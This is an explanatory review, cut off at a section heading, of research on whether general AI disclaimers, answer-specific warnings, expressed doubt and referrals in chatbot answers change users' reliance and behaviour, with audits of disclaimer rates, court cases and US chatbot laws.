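# Do safety caveats in AI answers change what users do?

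## What is a safety caveat, and how often do AI assistants add one?

A safety caveat is any wording in or beside an AI assistant's answer that warns of error or danger, or directs the user to other help. Examples include the line under ChatGPT's text box about possible mistakes, the sentence "this is not medical advice", and an instruction never to mix bleach with ammonia. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about medicines, money and law in the same fluent tone whether the answer is right or wrong, and even a correct answer can be dangerous to someone who misses a detail. Caveats are meant to address both problems. Researchers have begun to test whether caveats in AI answers change what people do, and they have studied product labels, medicine leaflets, computer security warnings and workplace signs for much longer.

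A safety caveat can be a general reminder, a specific warning or a referral. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A general reminder is the same whatever the answer says, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." A specific warning concerns a named danger or doubt about a particular answer. The assistant might say, "Ibuprofen taken with warfarin can cause serious bleeding in the stomach, so do not combine them." An example of doubt, from an answer to a different question, is "I am not sure this dose is right for a child." A referral is advice to consult a professional, an emergency service or a crisis line. The assistant might tell the warfarin user to ask a pharmacist before taking any painkiller, and to go to an emergency department if they vomit blood.

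Real answers mix the three, which can be hard to tell apart. "I am not a doctor" is a general reminder even when it appears inside the answer. "Consult your doctor" is a referral in form, but when it is attached to every reply about health, a person on warfarin learns no more about their own risk from it than from the line about mistakes.

### The steps between a warning and an action

A caveat can change what a user does only if the user notices it, reads it, understands it, believes it and judges that it applies to them. This chain usually comes from the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues introduced in 1999. In the model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who processes it in stages, and the process can stop at any stage. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter,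 Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists the stages as attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and behaviour. A later version, described in *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010), divides attention in two, because a warning has to attract attention and then hold it. It also includes the warning's surroundings, such as the other text on a label.

In a chat window, a one-line caveat competes for the user's attention mostly with the answer itself. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and got answers averaging 377 words from one version of the model and 451 from another.

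Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of 1,000 users notice a caveat, 80% of those read it, and 80% of those remaining at each further step understand it, believe it, and think it applies to them. About 330 users (0.8⁵ = 0.33) get through all five steps. If 80% of those do what the caveat asks, which researchers call compliance or adherence, the final count is about 260, even though each step loses only 20%. If better wording helped 95% of readers understand the caveat, the share who get through the five steps would rise only from 33% to 39%. If only 20% of users notice the caveat, 8% get through, and better wording would raise that only slightly.

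Real rates are less independent than this. A user who already worries about bleeding is more likely both to notice the warning and to believe it, and some people would have phoned the pharmacist without a caveat. Still, the arithmetic is a fair guide to where the three kinds of caveat are likely to fail. A general reminder is easy to understand and hard to disbelieve, so it is weakest at the first step, where people stop seeing it, and at the fifth, where they see it but do not make the connection to the answer in front of them that a specific warning would state.

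Older research on physical warnings also favours specific ones, for much the same reason. Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, a description of the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. The parts should be explicit, so "Severe lung injury can result" is better than saying vaguely that the reader could be injured. In the studies they reviewed, more explicit warnings were associated with greater perceived danger and more use of protective equipment. The warfarin warning above includes the last three parts in a single sentence. "AI can make mistakes. Check important information" has only a vague hazard and instruction, with no consequence, and readers must work out which information is important.

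### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

A warning about bleeding is meant to make the user do or avoid something specific. A reminder that AI can be wrong is meant to make the user more suspicious in general, so researchers have to look for its effect in how people use the answer. Reliance means acting on the assistant's answer, whether or not the user claims to trust it. For example, someone who calls chatbots useless but doesn't take ibuprofen because a chatbot advised against it has relied on the chatbot.

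Over-reliance is following a wrong answer, as when a user takes ibuprofen with warfarin after reading in an assistant's answer that the combination is safe. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct answer, as when a man with crushing chest pain reads that he should call an ambulance but doesn't call because the advice came from a chatbot.

A general reminder doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can lead users to reject right answers along with wrong ones. If an assistant were right 90 times in 100 and a reminder made users reject one answer in ten at random, they would reject nine right answers for every wrong one. The reminder can help only if users are more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones, or if they check answers before deciding.

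In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (checking it, whether or not that turns up the error) and reliance. People can be skeptical without checking, or they can check, miss the error, and rely on the answer more confidently than before. In most of the studies reviewed, researchers measured reliance and only inferred the other two. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions reviewed.

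### How common caveats are

Medical disclaimers had almost vanished from AI answers by 2025, according to the best-known count. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, drawn from what people search for online, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They also gave 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin) to models that can read pictures. They submitted each item to each model three times. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For the images, it fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

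The fall looks less smooth in the detailed results than in those figures. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety. The 1.05% for images is also inconsistent with the paper's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammogram readings, 68.8% of chest X-ray readings and 26.0% of skin readings, and the simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. The 0.97% for text does match the underlying results.

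Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They deliberately left out advice to see a doctor, reasoning that it does not disclose the model's limitations. Their count therefore covers one kind of general reminder and also excludes specific warnings.

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted differently and got nearly the opposite picture. The study took 227 real questions from an online medical service, which a doctor and a psychologist sorted into low, intermediate and high urgency, and put them to four models in July 2025. Each answer then got a score from 1 to 5:

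1. no disclaimer and no referral
2. a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
3. advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse
4. plain advice to see a doctor
5. advice to see one urgently

About 97% of the 908 answers told the user, in some form, to consult a professional. All four models used more pressing wording as the questions grew more urgent, and only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions scored below 4. The models differed more at the very top of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 used urgent wording for most of the high-urgency questions, while GPT-4o did so for at most about half.

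GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 appear in both studies, and the results for Grok 3 differ clearly. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis found plain or urgent advice to see a doctor in 89% of them. Both can be right, because the studies counted different things. Reis's scale can also miss disclaimers, because it records only the highest level an answer reaches. An answer that begins with "I am not a doctor" and ends with "see your GP" scores 4, and its disclaimer is not counted.

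In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) applied both definitions to the same 35,055 answers to mental health questions, collected from 41 models, many of them released in 2026. Advice to consult a professional appeared in 85% of the answers. A statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified appeared in 11%. The first figure may be somewhat high, since an AI model did the counting. In a sample that people also coded, that model found such advice in 85% of answers and the human coders found it in 74%.

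How often assistants add a caveat depends heavily on who seems to be asking. The audit presented each case in three versions, as a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Models advised patients and relatives to see a professional 95% of the time and clinicians 66%, which seems sensible. The "not a doctor" statement depends much more on the model. Twenty-one of the 41 models used it in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus used it in 91%. The table gives the rates for some of the newer models when the user writes as a patient.

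| Model | Advises seeing a professional | States that it is an AI, not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 76% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern in these statements across developers or generations, which is evidence against a steady decline. Grok went from none in the 2025 count to 40% in theirs, though the two counts used different questions. Qwen fell from 91% to 4% within a few releases.

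In the audit, specific warnings were nearly universal for one hazard. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a family of sedatives that can cause dependence), 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug is not a first choice. The rate is this high partly because the danger is well known, and no comparable figure exists for medical dangers as a whole.

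Almost all of these counts come from the programming interface that developers use, where answers differ from those ordinary users see. In 2026, Pu and colleagues compared the two with a very narrow test, counting only answers with a sentence in which the model limited its own role with "I can't" or "I cannot". With GPT-5.4, such a sentence appeared in 42.0% of answers through the programming interface and 24.7% in ChatGPT. With GPT-5.3, the shares were 10.0% and 6.0%, and in ChatGPT Health, the product's special mode for health questions, 0.8%. An audit through the programming interface can therefore overstate how often patients see this kind of sentence. It also misses the reminder that the app shows every user under the text box, because that reminder is not part of any answer.

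Smaller studies report widely different rates, as expected when each defines a disclaimer differently. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, on children's hip X-rays, reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues had found that the rate for the same family of models dropped to 1% or 2% on images by late 2024. The hip study counted any explicit statement that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis, including a line telling parents that the child's medical team must review the X-ray. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, on low back pain, reports disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images. Some of the strongest models included them in nearly all text answers but in none about images. A benchmark called *MIRA* (2026) grades how heavily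 an answer is hedged, from no disclaimers to mostly disclaimers. This is useful because a yes-or-no count treats one well-placed line the same as a caveat in every paragraph.

On present evidence, a person who asks a current AI assistant about their health will very probably read advice to see a professional, but probably won't read that the assistant isn't a doctor unless they use one of a few models. The claim that AI has stopped warning people is true only of statements that the assistant isn't a doctor.

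### Why developers add caveats

One reason to add caveats is to protect users. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer because readers may take fluent text for a clinician's advice, and they want the wording to vary with the seriousness of the case. Developers have a commercial reason to leave disclaimers out. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher whom O'Donnell quotes in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, suggests that dropping them may be one way to win trust and increase use. This is a guess about motive, and nobody has shown that it explains the decline in disclaimers. Developers also write their own rules about when their models should add a caveat.

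Liability is the second reason, and the legal record on it is thin and mixed. The main American case is *Walters v. OpenAI*. Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. After several failed attempts, it generated an invented account in which the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

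The court gave three independent grounds for its decision, and the warnings bear directly on the first, that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output for fact. The other two concerned OpenAI's fault and the lack of recoverable damages. The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault, because the judge counted repeating them as part of the care the company had taken, according to Thyagarajan in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

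The ruling does not show that a general disclaimer would always be enough. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. He had also received warnings specific to this answer. The think tank AEI points to a passage in which the judge notes that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he had supplied and had no information about the period in question. The defence would have a much harder case against a first-time user who had seen only the line under the text box.

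In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees, over a wrong answer from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued, among other things, that the correct policy was on another page, which the chatbot's answer had linked to. The tribunal member found that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another.

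The tribunal had no disclaimer about errors to consider, so its decision does not settle how much protection one would have given Air Canada. The airline did try to rely on the terms of its tariff, but the argument failed because it never produced the relevant text. The reasoning still weakens the defence that users were free to check. Air Canada lost even though it had provided a link to the right answer, which is about as much help with checking as a company can give. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure appears to give an organisation limited protection. It probably also matters that Walters complained of what a third party had read about him, while Moffatt was a customer who had lost money by following the company's own advice.

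The third reason is that some laws now require caveats. California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. In online chats, the notice must stay visible throughout. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The law applies to health providers, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot's answer to someone who asks the warfarin question at home.

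Two further laws deal with AI companions, chatbots built for continuing, human-like relationships. New York's took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours in a long one. They must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and a protocol that includes referral to crisis services. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must report annually to the state's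 Office of Suicide Prevention. In Europe, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also relies on telling people that they are dealing with AI.

All three state laws require a fixed notice telling users what they are talking to, as well as a way to reach human help, but none requires the sentence about bleeding.

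## Does a general reminder that AI can be wrong change what users do?

A general reminder might make people slightly more careful with an AI's advice, but nobody has shown this convincingly. Two randomised trials came closest to testing this. In one, medical students changed their diagnoses about equally often with and without the reminder. In the other, a disclaimer seemed to help people tell good advice from bad on logic questions, but its effect was unclear when they guessed how many beans were in a jar. Most of the other experiments measured what people believed, and the standard warning that AI can make mistakes had no detectable effect on those beliefs.

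### Medical students and a second opinion

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT shows its users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit both of the diagnoses students could choose from. After choosing, students read feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and they could then switch. The researchers randomly assigned which students saw the warning with the feedback.

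Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio for switching was 1.09, where 1 means no difference between the two groups. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.46 to 2.59.

That interval is too wide to support the paper's title. Without the warning, the switching rate was 15.3%, which is odds of 0.18. Multiplying those odds by the two ends of the interval, 0.46 and 2.59, gives switching rates of about 8% and 32%. (These rates are approximate because the ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for each student answering several cases.) So a trial of this size could not rule out that the warning halved the students' use of the advice, or that it doubled it.

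Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their reliance much further. They base this on the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their own answer towards an adviser's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). The students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in a meta-analysis of earlier research on advice.

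The comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the gap may come from the type of question. A student with two options can only stay or switch, so each decision scores 0 or 1 and the average is the switching rate. Researchers usually use this measure for numerical estimates, where people can move partway toward the advice. The 15% figure could still fall by half, so it left some room for a warning to have an effect. A better test would show the same warning to people who rely heavily on the AI.

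Both diagnoses fitted each case, so switching was neither over-reliance nor under-reliance, and even a large drop in switching would not have shown that the warning improved decisions. The warning may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the students who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who saw no warning, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

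### Logic questions and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 American crowdworkers to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice generated with GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time so that they could measure reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately.

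A quarter of the participants saw the same disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice. It was written in the assistant's voice and reminded them to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem, because the assistant might not have the full context.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, and calculated three measures:

- **Following good advice:** when the advice would have improved the answer, how often the participant took it.
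- **Rejecting bad advice:** when the advice would have made the answer worse or no better, how often the participant ignored it.
- **Ratio of good to bad reliance:** the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. At 1, people follow advice equally often whether it is good or bad. Above 1, they are telling the two apart to some degree.

Without a disclaimer, participants followed 66% of the good advice on the logic questions and 56% of the bad advice, a ratio of about 1.17. The table gives the results for all four groups.

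| Group (logic questions) | Following good advice | Rejecting bad advice | Ratio of good to bad reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The disclaimer group followed slightly more of the good advice and clearly less of the bad. It was the only group whose ratio rose significantly (p = 0.04).

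I would not put much weight on that p-value, however.

The researchers compared the disclaimer with plain advice on 12 measures across the two tasks, so one p-value below 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The tests also appear to be one-sided, because two groups with the same rate get a p-value of 0.5, while a two-sided test would give a value near 1. A two-sided test would raise the p-value for this result to about 0.08. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all four groups, participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between the AI's answer and their own.

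In the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio, however strictly the researchers defined following the advice. Under the strictest definition, which required participants to adopt the suggested number almost completely, the disclaimer raised the rejection of bad advice from 0.68 to 0.79 (p = 0.02). The rate of following good advice fell from 0.47 to 0.39, though that drop could be chance. On average, participants moved less towards whatever number the AI gave them.

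The value of that kind of general caution depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the strict figures are right, the disclaimer makes people ignore 8 more of every 100 pieces of good advice and 11 more of every 100 pieces of bad advice. That is a small net gain when half the advice is bad. But if the advice is better than the user's own answer nine times in ten, users lose about seven good decisions and avoid about one bad one in every 100 disagreements. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the disclaimer does more good than harm only when more than about 42% of the advice is bad. It could still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer is far more dangerous than ignoring a right one, as with some drug doses.

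The other two interventions also made people more cautious. One coloured the words for which the model's confidence was lower, and the other left out the final answer so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning. On the logic questions, both led participants to reject bad advice significantly more often. Participants also followed good advice less often, but not significantly so. Colouring the words made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Participants took much longer when the answer was left out, while the disclaimer added hardly any time.

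The disclaimer may also have helped people judge how confident to be. On the logic questions, participants across the four groups gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. Only in the disclaimer group did people who followed bad advice gain significantly less confidence than people who followed good advice. Outside an experiment, people who have doubts about an answer might go on to check it.

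### Why the two trials differ

The two results may not conflict. On the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced how often participants followed bad advice from 56% to 44%, an odds ratio of about 0.62. That ratio is well inside the interval from the medical-student trial, so that trial could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the two groups relied on the AI to different degrees to begin with. The students had years of training in the subject and rarely switched their answers. The crowdworkers did only modestly better than guessing on the logic questions and followed more than half of even the bad advice, so there was much more room for a disclaimer to change their behavior.

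The wording differed too. Many of the students had probably seen ChatGPT's standard line before, whereas the crowdworkers read a new sentence that gave a reason for checking. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect over long use. Most respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) already knew that AI makes errors. They rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy", but this preference doesn't show that such advice would make them check more often.

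The researchers had asked the crowdworkers not to use outside sources, so a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice could only make them think again. In ordinary use, a reminder might help mostly by prompting people to consult a pharmacist or a reliable website, which this trial could not measure. No newer randomised trial of a general reminder seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### What reminders do to belief

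The best evidence that the short reminder does very little comes from *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiment, 603 American adults read either a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics or an unrelated article about a radio host. Some readers of the economics article then saw ChatGPT's standard reminder that it can make mistakes. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with claims about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

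The standard line did not significantly change either rating. Under the researchers' assumptions about how large an effect might be, the data on agreement with the claims were almost six times as likely if the line had no effect as if it had one. The long passage lowered general trust in AI, but its readers were about as persuaded by the article as people who saw no warning.

This also counts against Kiyak and colleagues' explanation of their result. The article clearly swayed its readers, so a warning had plenty of influence to remove, but the same sentence about mistakes didn't remove it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had become more suspicious of AI did not know enough economics to find the article's flaws.

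Their second experiment, with 620 people, fits that account. ChatGPT's article now included invented experts and statistics. A longer passage about the weaknesses of AI again reduced general trust but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article's claims (p = 0.071). A 77-word correction, which described the article's evidence as largely incorrect and summarised criticisms of the theory, did reduce agreement. The effects of the passage and the correction did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that correcting the content works better. Readers who got both did not differ significantly in agreement from people who had never read the misleading article.

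Readers were also about equally persuaded whether the article named ChatGPT or a human as its author. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, a dissertation by Henestrosa (2025), similarly concludes that readers may not care whether a person or an AI wrote a text. If so, a reminder about AI's failings would have little effect, because readers weren't judging the text by its author.

In many cases people may not take in the reminder at all. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a conversation with a fictional chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Ratings of its objectivity dropped slightly, by less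 than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were far more strongly related to their ratings than the disclaimer was.

Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the chatbot's data sources. There was still no significant effect after they were excluded, so inattention cannot fully explain the result. The information in the conversation was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the disclaimer would lower belief in a wrong answer.

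A survey of medical advice has a similar problem. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn, and found no consistent link between disclaimers and people's stated wish for a second opinion. However, six of the seven answers with disclaimers were accurate, while four of the eight without them were inaccurate. Bad advice alone can make people want a second opinion, which could hide any effect of the disclaimers. The disclaimers also varied in wording, and some included advice to consult a professional.

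However, Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that explanations of how AI generates text, reminders that it makes errors and prompts to think about accuracy reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. This result covers a mix of measures given before people read the misinformation, some of them much fuller than one line under a text box, so it is weak evidence of what that line achieves alone.

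### Do disclaimers make an AI seem more honest?

Some researchers worry that disclaimers backfire, because an AI that admits its limits seems honest and so earns more trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) makes this argument from a survey of 52 people, who rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI. The passages had either no disclaimer, one in small or bold text at the end, or a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

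The ratings are hard to trust because, on a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average even when the page had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it had one in bold. The evidence for the honesty effect comes from written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Some people evidently react this way, but the comments aren't enough to tell how many do, or whether the effect outweighs the caution that others feel.

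Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), in *Always Check Important Information!*, offer a better test. In three experiments, they varied what readers learned about AI before judging scientific texts it had written. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference to the text's credibility compared with none. Longer disclaimers about AI's limitations raised credibility, which fits the honesty argument, but so did disclaimers about its strengths, which that argument can't explain. Perhaps any extra information about the AI makes readers more comfortable with what it writes. In the first experiment, credibility was no different whether readers learned about strengths or limitations.

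Spearing and colleagues used long passages that were even franker about AI's faults, and these lowered trust in both experiments. Admitting faults may increase trust for some readers and some wordings, but so far there is no good evidence that "AI can make mistakes" makes people trust an assistant more.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The hope is that these reminders will make users less attached to the chatbots. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argue in an opinion paper that the reminders may fail to do this and could hurt lonely people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case.

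Studies have shown that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found the same in accounts of teenagers' use of AI companions. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not stop the teenagers from feeling guilt, obligation, or grief.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that a reminder could deepen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. In MSUToday (2026), the researchers add that this could lead users to give away more private information. For someone isolated, it may also hurt to be reminded that the one source of support they feel they have is not a person. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear that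 a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot, though the message doesn't show that a reminder would cause such a wish.

The case for reminders is that treating a chatbot as a person can cause harm. *Tool or Companion?* argues that simulated empathy, constant validation and human-like behaviour may gradually change how users see themselves and other people, though it notes that some of these mechanisms are still untested. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using a chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's loneliness or relationships, but its effect on their relationships appeared to depend on whether they saw it as humanlike. A reminder that made the chatbot seem less human might limit that influence.

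A user who knows that the companion is software may not be thinking about it three hours into an emotional conversation, and the studies of what users know do not test a reminder at that moment. Some users may also be confused about what they are talking to, and the reminder would tell them something new.

Deciding whether to show a reminder is hardest for lonely users, because it might protect them from dependence, but they may also lose the most if it spoils the comfort they get from an AI companion. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reviews research that links heavy companion use and weak support from other people to lower well-being. It also describes a large Japanese study in which companion use was most strongly linked to feeling better among the loneliest people.

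Neither argument rests on a trial that gave reminders to some companion users and not to others. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk of reminders depends on the conversation, and they want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. New York's rule sets the timing of reminders regardless of what the user is talking about.

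## Do warnings about a particular answer, and advice to get help, work better?

Stating doubt within an answer has a clearer effect on what people do than a general reminder. In the best trial so far, people who read "I'm not sure, but" at the start of some of an AI's medical answers agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Links to sources may be more useful, because they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. There is less evidence on referrals, and most of it comes from crisis services. In one trial, a short exchange about people's worries seemed to make them more likely to seek help, but a later trial of the same idea found no effect.

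### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer unaided. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had copied these answers almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

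One group saw plain AI answers. In the second group, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half expressed impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group had no AI. All four groups could search the web.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
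|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

(These are estimates from several statistical models, so the last two columns do not average exactly to the overall figure. For the group without AI, "agreed" means that people happened to reach the same answer.)

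First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal doubt changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. People without the AI did slightly better than every other group, which makes sense given that the AI was wrong half the time and that 93% of them searched the web, compared with 19% of people who saw plain answers. First-person doubt undid most of the harm from using an unreliable AI, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw that doubt were still 17 points less accurate than people who did not see its answer.

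Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so a right answer was as likely to begin with "I'm not sure" as a wrong one. This isolated the effect of the wording, but it also meant that people couldn't use the wording to tell which answers were wrong. In effect, the trial tested a general reminder attached to half the answers.

Within the first-person group, doubt of that kind lowered users' accuracy from about 93% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong. If those figures are correct, doubt placed at random improves accuracy overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time. The threshold is about 43% for impersonal doubt, which had larger effects in both directions within its own group. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would therefore make its users less accurate by hedging at random.

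If the same hedges had appeared only on wrong answers, average accuracy would have been about 3 points higher with first-person doubt and 7 points higher with impersonal doubt. This assumes that people would react to well-placed hedges as they did to randomly placed ones, but they might well take hedges more seriously once they learned that they were usually justified.

It is less certain that first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt. Impersonal doubt reduced agreement with the hedged answers from 84.7% to 70.9%, a statistically significant drop. First-person doubt reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance. The first-person group may have done better overall because seeing doubt in some answers made people doubt the others too. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in that group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and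 the group given plain answers.

Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people think the AI was weak, while "it's not clear" made them think the question was hard. Participants' explanations fit this, since 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. But the researchers did not test this explanation.

The hedges also led some people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. This may be why accuracy rose. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for plain answers.

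### Doubt that matches the model's confidence

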